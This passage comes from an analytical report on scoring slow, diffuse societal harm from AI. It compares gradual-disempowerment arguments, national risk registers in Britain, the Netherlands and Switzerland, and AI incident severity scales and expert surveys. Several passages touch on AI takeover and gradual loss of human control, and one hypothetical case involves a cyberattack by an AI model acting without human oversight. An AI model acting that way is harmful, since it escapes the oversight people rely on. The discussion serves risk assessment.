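Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slower change. They think organizations will require AI systems to perform well on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and predicts work will "change yet mostly stay the same".

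Yet Narayanan and Kapoor include large job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding among the systemic risks they call "unlikely to be existential" but "still extremely serious". They also think Kasirzadeh relies too heavily on cyberattackers and other malicious actors, because they consider the ordinary pursuit of profit enough to cause concern. So a person can reject the existential claim and still want these harms on a severity scale.

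Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out people fighting back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union's labor protections may absorb job losses better than American institutions can, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI. Such divergence makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

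He goes too far in saying the two papers describe only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative collapse includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss government regulation at length before arguing that it could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why resistance might weaken. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because police may refuse to suppress them. If AI weakened both kinds of leverage, people would be most able to resist early, when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

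*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for optimism about adaptation. Its finding is probably a better guide to repeated shocks, such as a series of cyberattacks, than to a steady decline with no obvious setback to learn from. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, noting that societies have often corrected themselves in the past but won't necessarily do so with AI.

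His argument is also less reassuring than it first appears, because he expects resistance to AI to cause major social conflict, possibly including revolution or war. If he is right, slow harm is less likely to end in quiet surrender but could still cause a sudden catastrophe.

### Reversing the damage

If people can repair a slow harm once they notice it, they have less reason to treat it like a catastrophe. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual problem would become easier to understand as it developed, and people could use powerful AI to help solve it.

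Whether slow harm becomes as severe as a sudden catastrophe depends partly on whether people notice it in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over military AI might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies could detect this trend earlier, but says the concept of gradual loss of control still needs a formal definition. Even if people notice a problem, they may not agree on a remedy, as has often happened with climate change.

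Damage to institutions as severe as in Case D, the country whose courts and press lose their independence, is not always permanent. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after about two generations, but attribute these transitions partly to the governments' need to invest in education and the rule of law. A government that could use AI to do educated citizens' work would need those citizens less, so these transitions may be a poor guide to whether countries would recover once AI can do that work.

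Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose economic power. Even if human labor became worthless, people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax the income AI systems generated and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such redistribution would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. People who lived entirely on these payments could not fall back on work if the payments stopped.

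Davidson accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated. But he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI systems that do what their developers intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not. This is an important objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a weaker one to including the harm on a severity scale, because a few dozen people holding nearly all the power would be a disaster for almost everyone else.

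Sienicki and Sienicki count a gradual loss of human influence as existential only if it is permanent and people no longer have a realistic way to restore that influence. Delegating decisions to AI doesn't qualify while people can still take the decisions back.

### Missing tipping points

Nobody has measured a tipping point for societal harm from AI. Kasirzadeh's argument relies on critical thresholds, but she leaves quantifying them to other work and lists early warning signals as an open question.

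Research on ecosystems suggests that such thresholds will be hard to find. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, looked for them in 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. According to the University of Oldenburg's *No safe operating space*, most of these showed that ecosystems responded more strongly under greater pressure, but only three contained statistical evidence of a threshold. The team then simulated data with and without thresholds. It could tell the two apart when the data contained little random variation, but moderate variation hid the thresholds.

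Failing to find a tipping point is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It is a stronger reason not to build a scale around one, because officials might not detect a tipping point even with good data. Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that safe limits are "unlikely to be quantifiable", although other ecologists have defended the evidence for thresholds and their use in environmental management.

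Some evidence suggests that researchers can measure a society's fragility in hindsight. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied eight centuries of yearly construction and climate records from the southwestern United States. They found a loss of resilience before four of five major social transformations. But they already knew when the transformations had happened. Anyone who tried to do the same for AI would have only a few years of data and no known endpoint.

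The argument that slow harm can be severe does not depend on a sharp tipping point. Recovery could become a little harder each year until people had no realistic chance of it, without any single year being the turning point.

### Gains that outweigh the losses

AI may do so much good that a slow loss of influence is worth accepting. Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably served human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They still consider losing control an enormous loss, even if nobody ends up worse off than today, because humanity could no longer use its resources for the ends it chooses.

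This disagreement is partly about values, so better forecasts alone will not settle it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a possible middle position, in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

A severity scale could record the gains and losses separately. Cheaper medicine can reasonably offset some temporary unemployment. Using cheaper medicine to offset the loss of elections is much harder to justify, because people who later decided the exchange was a mistake could not undo it.

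### Total harm, permanence and later disasters

People who call slow harm catastrophic may mean that it is large in total, is irreversible, or makes a later sudden catastrophe more likely. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and a severity scale would have to account for each one differently.

A scale has to add up a diffuse harm over time to show that it is large in total. Suppose a medical chatbot gives slightly worse advice than the doctors it replaces, and 200 extra people die in the first year. If people fix the problem quickly enough to halve the deaths every year, the total will never exceed 400. If the deaths fall by only a tenth each year, the total will approach 2,000, more than thirty times the toll of the cyberattack in Case A. If nobody fixes the problem, the total will reach 2,000 in ten years and keep growing.

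When the harm shrinks by the same proportion each year, the eventual total is H / (1 − r), where H is the first year's harm and r is the fraction of each year's harm that remains the next year. The speed of adaptation can therefore matter more than the initial harm. A scale based only on the first year would give all three versions of the chatbot the same score.

A harm can be irreversible even if its total is small. The death of a small language may affect few people, but nobody can bring back its last native speakers. A scale could rate reversibility by expected recovery time (months, years, generations or never) and by whether the people who want to reverse the harm still have the means. OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion is a yes-or-no version of this. The rating should stay separate from the total, because adding up harm for as long as it lasts already partly accounts for permanence.

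A harm can also be small and reversible but make a disaster more likely. A country that neglects its systems for detecting epidemics may suffer almost no damage until an epidemic arrives. Suppose this neglect raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, even in years when nobody dies. To capture this, a scale needs to link the slow harm to the risk it increases, and it needs a rule to prevent double counting if officials have already raised the epidemic's score.

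The table applies these questions to the diffuse test cases. The answers are judgments, and the cases lack the detail to make them firm.

| Case | Total harm | Reversibility | Link to other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: lost jobs | A million years of work | Mostly reversible, though some careers never recover | Possible unrest |
| C: worse judgment of news | Unknown without a measure of the consequences | Possibly reversible through education and better media | More people may ignore warnings in an emergency |
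| D: weaker courts and press | No accepted unit | Slow and uncertain, perhaps taking generations | Officials can hide other dangers more easily |

A scale that only added up losses would rank the layoffs above the collapse of the courts and press, even though the layoffs are probably much easier to reverse.

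## How national risk registers score social and political damage

Emergency planners have long had to compare unlike harms, because the same officials prepare for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland each publish a method for doing this, and all three give some weight to social or political damage, such as public outrage or lost confidence in the state. These methods provide a practical test of whether Case D, in which courts and the press lose their independence, can be scored on the same scale as a cyberattack.

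The procedure is similar in each country. Officials write a scenario that describes how one risk could unfold. Experts estimate how likely it is and rate its damage on several dimensions, such as deaths, cost and disrupted services. In Britain and Switzerland, officials then combine the ratings into one impact figure and plot it against likelihood on a grid. The score applies to the scenario rather than the risk in general, so it depends heavily on which scenario officials choose.

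### The British scale

British officials score a "reasonable worst case". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, it is a disease that makes half the population ill. Without this rule, according to an older internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

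The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition*, the source of the figures below, rates each scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years, or within two years if somebody causes it deliberately, because malicious threats change faster.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
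| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The July 2026 edition seems to keep these anchors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limits of 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds for the register's "moderate" level.

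Each band of deaths is about five times as large as the one below it, while each band of money is ten times as large. Based on the bottom of each band, one death is therefore equivalent to about £1 million at level 1 and about £10 million at level 5. Nothing in the register suggests that this was intended.

Officials rate each risk in the register on seven dimensions: human welfare, behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international effects. Political damage has no dimension of its own, so officials have to fit it into the others. Harm to the criminal justice system counts under security, a loss of "soft power" under international effects, and public outrage under behavior, but a decline in press independence has no obvious place.

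The government does not explain exactly how it combines the seven ratings into a single score. The 2025 edition states only that officials do so, while the 2026 guide describes the score as "driven by the most severe consequences". The method matters for political harm, which may be extreme on one dimension and close to zero on the rest. Averaging the ratings would give such harm a much lower score than taking the highest one.

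### Chronic risks and AI

Britain used to score some slow harms the same way as sudden ones. Under the method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had to write the scenario for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase or decrease over a set period. They could then rate it on the usual scales.

The UK government dropped chronic risks from its classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register based on it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) records that they were last included in the 2020 register. Besides its doubts about probabilistic scoring for such risks, the government gives two practical reasons. A register that covers only emergencies is easier for emergency planners to use, and governments deal with chronic risks by changing policy, whereas a flood needs an immediate response.

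The practical reasons make sense for a planning tool. Water tankers are useful whether a pipe has burst or a hacker has shut down a treatment plant, and no equivalent stockpile exists for weakened courts. But the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) web page also describes the register as outlining "the most serious risks facing the United Kingdom", so readers could easily conclude that a risk missing from it is less serious.

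The Cabinet Office estimated that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and that serious and organized crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year. By these estimates, a single year of either would reach level 5, the same impact level as a pandemic. Officials moved organized crime out of the register because they had reclassified it as chronic, and they did not cite its cost as a reason.

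The UK Government no longer scores chronic risks. For each of the 26 on its list, it reviews the evidence, explores possible futures in workshops, and maps how the risk might interact with others. It then describes the current situation, some possible developments and examples of remedies. It suggests that organizations pick several chronic risks, write a scenario that combines them, and trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead or further. This could be a good way to find neglected problems, but a minister couldn't use it to judge whether disinformation is worse than plant pests, both of which are on the list.

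Chronic risks can still affect the scores of sudden ones. Under the UK government's current rules, the department responsible for each risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, blamed underinvestment in public services and widespread inequality for making Covid-19 worse in his foreword to the chronic analysis. Under this rule, weaker courts affect a score only to the extent that they make some emergency more likely or more damaging, but the loss of fair trials is not scored in itself.

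The UK government lists the impacts of AI as a chronic risk, but it also considers how AI changes the emergencies in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that covers the economy and society as well as loss of control, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

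The division has also become less strict. In July 2026, the government added interference in democratic processes to the register of emergencies. The entry, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, covers attacks on election infrastructure, leaks of stolen information and "deterioration of the online information space". The last item resembles Case C, the slow fall in people's ability to recognize true news. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government had just announced tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations, which also look like remedies for a chronic risk.

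### Dutch classes of social unrest

The Dutch method has criteria written specifically for political and social harm. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), a group of research institutes and intelligence services, sets them out in its scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The guide groups 18 impact criteria under six national interests, including physical safety and political stability. Analysts rate a scenario on each criterion from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and also rate its likelihood from A to E. The results help the government write its national security strategy, according to ANV's *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023).

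Criterion 5.2 covers damage to the democratic state under the rule of law. It applies when a scenario harms the working of political representation, public administration, the police and security services, or the courts. It also applies when parts of government or other citizens stop people from exercising their constitutional rights. Case D fits almost exactly, since its courts lose their independence and its press can no longer publish freely.

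Criterion 5.3 covers relations between groups in society. Analysts score it without counting anything, by choosing the class that best matches the emotions, behavior and social consequences they expect.

| Class | Emotion | Behavior | Social consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: limited | Public indignation | Bad press, unrest on social media | Worse image of certain groups or businesses |
| B: considerable | Fear, anger, aversion or apathy in some groups | Temporary protests, violence, looting or hoarding | Temporary unrest, more polarization, less solidarity |
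| C: serious | The same emotions across society | People reject other groups, take the law into their own hands or withdraw | Distrust between citizens, social exclusion, segregation |
| D: very serious | Hostility | Intimidation, violent incidents, political murder | Physical exclusion of outsiders |
| E: catastrophic | Hostility on a large scale | Widespread intimidation, a series of attacks or murders | Several hostile groups in direct opposition |

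If the columns indicate different classes, analysts use the class from the behavior column. Fear and anger that people don't act on therefore score an A rather than a B. The guide doesn't treat anger as harmful in itself, because a mild protest can release tension and bring people together. This is more careful than counting outrage, but it can understate harms that cause little visible change in behavior. If citizens slowly stopped trusting one another without rioting or withdrawing from public life, analysts could find it hard to justify a high class.

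ANV acknowledges that societies become unstable mainly through long-term processes, but it limits criterion 5.3 to "game changing" incidents or crises, which shift society away from the path it was already on. It gives the example of a riot after a police shooting. The underlying cause is long-standing discrimination and segregation, and chance partly determines which shooting leads to a riot. Under this criterion, analysts should therefore ignore the riot itself and assess whether the shooting and its aftermath have lasting effects, for instance by giving minorities further evidence of discrimination.

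This rule sensibly avoids blaming one incident for decades of discrimination, but it also makes that discrimination part of the baseline, which gets no score. If AI systems made a society slightly more hostile every year, the rule would count that trend as part of the baseline too, and score only a sudden departure from it.

The guide covers impact and likelihood but has no chapter on how to weight or combine the 18 criteria. The method could change which risks rank highest. Suppose analysts gave Case D an E for damage to democracy and found that no other criterion applied. If they converted the letters to numbers from 1 to 5 and scored criteria that did not apply as 0, Case D would average 5/18, or about 0.3, while a drought rated B on six criteria would average about 0.7. Keeping the ratings separate would avoid this result, but readers would have to weigh them themselves.

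### Swiss damage in francs

Switzerland converts all damage into money and adds it up. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes 12 indicators of damage and gives a price for each. In principle, each price is roughly what society would pay to avoid one more unit of that damage.

| Indicator | Unit | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Person | 7.4 million |
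| Casualties | Person with a life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| People requiring assistance | Person for a day | 250 |
| Ecosystem damage | Square kilometer for a year | 330,000 |
| Asset losses and response costs | Franc | 1 |
| Lost economic output | Franc | 1 |
| Supply disruptions | Person for a day | 500 |
| Disruption of public order and security | Person for a day | 500 |
| Violation of territorial integrity | Severity class | Middle value of the class |
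| Damage to cultural heritage | Severity class | Middle value of the class |
| Damage to national reputation | Severity class | Middle value of the class |
| Loss of public confidence in government | Severity class | Middle value of the class |

Less serious injuries and less important supplies count for a fraction of the full price. The last four indicators have no natural unit. To score a loss of confidence in government, experts choose one of eight classes based on how significant the loss is and how long it lasts. The office then gives that class the same value as the matching class of asset losses.

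Every indicator has the same class boundaries and middle values in francs, so the scale for deaths shows how much each class is worth. The highest class of deaths begins above 10,000 and has a middle value of 17,000. On this scale, the office values each death at 5 million francs. It adds the other 2.4 million, for lost work and spending, directly to the total. The highest class is therefore worth 17,000 × 5 million, or 85 billion francs. A loss of confidence in that class counts for as much as about 11,500 deaths at the full value of 7.4 million francs each.

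The figure is less well supported than its precision suggests, because a study of what people would pay to avoid accidents supports only the price of a death. The price of lost confidence comes from matching one set of classes to another. The office uses money so that scenarios with very different kinds of damage can be compared, and all such schemes face the general problem of converting harms into money.

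Experts choose the classes in workshops of six to 25 people. Each person writes down an estimate before hearing the others, the group discusses the highest and lowest, and participants can then revise their figures. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first. Of the 265 experts who contributed to the latest analysis, 68% worked in the public sector and 6% in academia. This mix is reasonable for earthquakes and power cuts, but it means that mostly public employees estimate how much an event would reduce confidence in government.

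### Case A and Case D

The Swiss prices allow a direct comparison of the cyberattack with the decline of courts and press, assuming both happen in Switzerland and a dollar is worth 0.8 francs.

1. In Case A, 60 deaths at 7.4 million francs each come to 444 million francs.
2. Property damage of $2 billion adds 1.6 billion francs, so the total is about 2.04 billion. Injuries and disrupted services would add more, but the case does not specify any.
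3. Case D has no deaths or property damage to count, so nearly everything depends on the class that experts choose for lost confidence in government.

| Class chosen for Case D | Value in francs | Compared with Case A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 850 million | Less than half as bad |
| 5 | 2.75 billion | About a third worse |
| 8 | 85 billion | More than 40 times as bad |

Case D could therefore rank well below or far above the cyberattack, depending on one judgment. Damage to national reputation would raise its total, but experts would have to choose a class for that damage too.

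A more basic problem with using this indicator for Case D is that it measures the public's confidence in government, not whether the government deserves it. A government that controlled the press could hide its failures and might become more popular as the courts grew weaker. The Swiss method could then record no loss. The Dutch criterion for democracy avoids this problem by assessing how the institutions themselves work.

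On the British scale, the 60 deaths in Case A reach level 3, and property damage of roughly £1.5 billion reaches level 4. If the most severe dimension decides the score, the attack gets a 4. Its likelihood is harder to rate because the register uses different periods for deliberate and accidental events, and an AI model acting without human oversight does not clearly belong to either group. For deliberate attacks, officials assess intent, capability and the vulnerability of the target, but intent is difficult to assess if no person intended the attack. With a 2% chance each year, the attack has about a 4% chance of happening within two years, which is level 3 for likelihood, and almost 10% within five, which is level 4.

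Case D has no clear British score. It could get a high rating for damage to the criminal justice system, but a zero for deaths and perhaps a low rating for outrage if the press no longer reported what was happening. It might not be scored at all, because a risk with zeros in several impact categories is unlikely to qualify for the assessment, according to the older method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

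The British register's economic dimension includes lost working hours, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. If each of the million workers laid off in Case B lost £30,000, the total would be £30 billion, which reaches level 5 and puts the layoffs above the cyberattack. Case B still falls outside the register because it isn't an emergency.

### Slow harm without a start date

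A scenario normally needs a starting point. In Case D, officials could choose the day parliament made judges easier to dismiss, but they would then be scoring only one step of an eight-year decline. Scoring steps separately can also make the harm look much milder than it is in total. On the British scale, ten events that each kill 150 people would each reach level 3, but the 1,500 deaths together would reach level 5.

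The older British method had officials list "compound" risks, where one problem makes another much worse, but it did not score these combinations either. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" is a compound risk.

Scoring likelihood poses a different difficulty for a process that has already begun. Its likelihood is 100%, but the top British band includes everything above 25%, so it scores the same as a risk with a 30% chance of happening. The UK government accepts such a low cutoff because all the risks in its assessment are relatively unlikely.

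Scoring the worst case can also hide a trend. The worst plausible outcome for a country's courts may be the same this year as last year, even if the courts have become noticeably weaker. Wide scoring bands also make gradual change harder to see. A harm that grew from 210 deaths to 990 would stay at level 4.

Official criticism of these methods has focused on pandemics. The UK government acknowledges that the Covid-19 inquiry made important recommendations about its risk assessments, and says it now uses several varied scenarios where a single one would be too narrow. Switzerland describes each hazard at three levels of intensity, "significant", "major" and "extreme", but scores only the "major" level so that hazards remain comparable. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection says scenarios guard against false precision because they show how several factors can combine to cause a disaster.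 More scenarios would help with slow harm only if some described gradual decline.

Parts of the existing methods could handle such a decline. The Dutch rating for lost territory already takes duration into account. An area of less than 100 square kilometers gets an A if it is unusable for up to six days, but a C if it is unusable for half a year or more. The Swiss method allows damage from slow developments, such as the spread of invasive species, to build up over years or decades. It also excludes damage that would have happened anyway, so the count for a heat wave leaves out the number of people who would have died of dehydration in an ordinary summer. The same subtraction is possible for AI harms, although nobody has data on years without AI as good as the data on ordinary summers.

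Britain's old rule for chronic risks is the simplest remedy. Officials could describe Case C as a fall of ten percentage points within five years, estimate the chance of a fall that large, and rate its consequences. They would no longer need a triggering event, and the likelihood estimate would be meaningful again. Case D spans eight years, so it would need a longer period.

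## AI severity scales with levels for societal harm

Several AI severity scales share the same harm categories. CSET, a research center at Georgetown, published the categories in 2023 without severity levels, and Simon Mylius, an AI governance researcher, later added them. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses his levels to rate reported incidents, and in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts used an adapted version to estimate the future harm from 24 AI risks.

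This scale has levels for damage to democracy and for a breakdown of truth and trust, which most company policies and state laws lack. It is hard to know whether harm to democracy at a given level is as severe as deaths at the same level.

### From categories to levels

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a CSET report, suggests ten categories of harm. Five are tangible: physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are intangible: harmful content, differential treatment, and violations of privacy, democratic norms, or human and civil rights.

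The list grew out of a year of work by CSET annotators, who labeled about 100 reported incidents. They agreed most consistently about deaths and less often about intangible harm. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

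The framework requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behavior. The AI needn't be the sole cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without it. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar test for pandemic losses, and the test is just as awkward to apply to diffuse harm. If people got worse at recognizing true news after years of using many chatbots and social networks, removing any one system might not have prevented the decline.

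Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes a scale that adds measurable criteria to the ten categories. He wanted software to do the rating because the number of reported incidents could grow too fast for human annotators. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classification systems to all the incidents in this public collection of reports.

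In Mylius's tool, a language model first summarizes the reports and identifies the harms, then rates each harm in a separate step. For the rating step, the model receives only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. These disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording rather than numbers, which include most of the societal ones.

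Mylius intended the levels to show relative severity only within a category, so that users could compare two privacy breaches but not a privacy breach with a death.

### The levels in numbers and words

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the scale for their expert panel. Their rubric, meaning the table of definitions that raters use, has ten columns. These are four of them:

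| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most moderately offensive material | At most minor violations, such as limited misinformation |
| 2: minor | More serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or false stories that affect thousands | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
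| 3: substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment, incitement to violence | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| 4: severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalization, unrest | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
| 5: catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Society breaks down, up to a global loss of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

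The physical and financial columns measure the same thing at every level, but the harmful content column shifts from describing material to describing a society. It begins with profanity and ends with civil wars and people unable to tell what is true. A rater can therefore place an offensive post or a collapsed society fairly easily, but neither description fits a country where people are gradually becoming worse at judging the news.

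The democracy column depends heavily on geographic scope. An authoritarian takeover of one country is level 4, however large the country is, and democratic collapse reaches level 5 only when it is global. The rubric doesn't define "authoritarian lock-in", which might cover a single country whose government nobody could ever remove.

Some pairings across columns are also hard to defend. Election interference is at the same level as a $10,000 loss, and an authoritarian takeover is at the same level as a $100 million loss. These pairings would be harmless if people used each column separately, as Mylius intended.

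### Why the incident tracker misses lost jobs

MIT's AI Incident Tracker now classifies about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*. In June 2025, MIT simplified the tracker's severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5 and tightened the definitions (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). It has since added three categories to the original ten: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which is damage to what people know or can know. MIT now says the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

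The tracker still rates one incident at a time, so better software and more categories don't solve the problem of diffuse harm. Suppose 4,000 employers each made 250 of the million layoffs in Case B, and each worker lost $50,000 in wages. Each employer's layoffs would cost workers $12.5 million, which is level 3 for financial loss. The losses would total $50 billion, but no rating would reflect that total because 4,000 ratings of level 3 don't add up to a higher level.

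Most of those layoffs would probably never enter the database. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two public collections and found that both define an incident as a single event. One of them, the AIAAIC repository, also requires the event to be sudden. Harms that accumulate without such an event, like a loss of human creativity, are therefore unlikely to appear. The researchers chose not to treat today's copyright violations as early signs that artists' work would lose value, because they considered this speculative.

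The incident counts are consistent with this explanation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzed a version of the tracker's data with 1,498 incidents. Only 24 of them, or 1.6%, were mainly about socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 567 about malicious actors. This ratio is weak evidence of which group does more damage, because a slow decline in wages may not produce an identifiable victim or a news story the way a scam does.

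MIT also assigns "negligible" to incidents with no reported harm of a given type. This is practical for a database, but readers cannot tell whether someone checked for the harm and found it tiny or no reporter looked for it.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own estimates. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and risk specialists. They ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

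The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels by how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts.

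An expert who gave 20 points to minor harm, 50 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic would be estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe. The mean severity would be (0.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 5), or 3.2.

The question covers all the harm a risk might cause over five years, rather than in one incident, so experts could add up small harms. One expert argued that AI scams already cost more than the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently the rubric's $100 billion divided by five. Scoring harm over a period can include job losses that the same levels would miss if applied to single incidents, much as Britain's old rule for chronic risks allowed.

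These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
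| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralization means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. The panel gave it almost the same mean severity as weapons and cyberattacks, so they did not treat sudden harms as obviously worse than slow ones. They gave false information a lower chance of catastrophe (12.8%, 95% CI 8.9% to 18.1%) than power centralization (18.0%, 95% CI 12.1% to 24.8%), but the intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain. The two risks had nearly the same mean severity because experts expected slightly worse harm from false information in the cases that stopped short of catastrophe.

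Experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with mitigations, making it one of only five risks above 10%. The others were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and power centralization. One expert explained that inequality is already "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and that automation could remove jobs while enriching the owners of AI. The mitigation scenario was deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined generous unemployment benefits and another a few retraining courses.

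The percentages are probably more useful as a record of concern than as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not their forecasting accuracy, and they cite research in which such experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may also be unusually worried about them. Comparisons between risks are a little more reliable, but different groups of experts rated each risk.

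### Money in place of power and truth

Experts combined all ten columns into one answer, so the 12.8% for false information is not the chance of a breakdown of truth and trust alone. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told them to use the highest level that applied when several types of harm were possible. A large enough financial loss could therefore make false information count as catastrophic even if most people could still recognize true news.

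Some of the experts' comments suggest this happened. One expert justified a rating for false information with the cost of scams, starting from about $10 billion a year in Australia alone. Another, discussing power centralization, imagined dominant companies driving AI startups out of business. The expert called the resulting losses to investors and creditors severe because they would be between $100 million and $10 billion. But investors' losses aren't the main reason people worry about a few companies controlling the economy.

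Other experts used the societal columns. One who considered AI-driven disinformation and surveillance chose the democracy column as the most relevant and thought damage to fair elections was very likely. Because the final percentages combine both ways of reasoning, nobody can tell how much of the 18.0% for power centralization reflects lost democracy rather than lost money.

The rubric also doesn't specify a baseline. One expert asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. The distinction matters particularly for unemployment. Another expert calculated that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be "catastrophic", even if society as a whole was flourishing. The lost pay would indeed total $100 billion, but each rater has to decide whether to subtract society's gains from the workers' losses.

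### The two rankings of overreliance

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. This category includes people who become emotionally dependent on AI or follow its advice in a medical emergency.

The two rankings came from different questions put to different groups. The 111 experts who claimed relevant knowledge used the rubric to rate the severity of overreliance. For the other ranking, all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list, without using the rubric. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their field because those risks came to mind easily, or may have cared about something the rubric did not fully capture.

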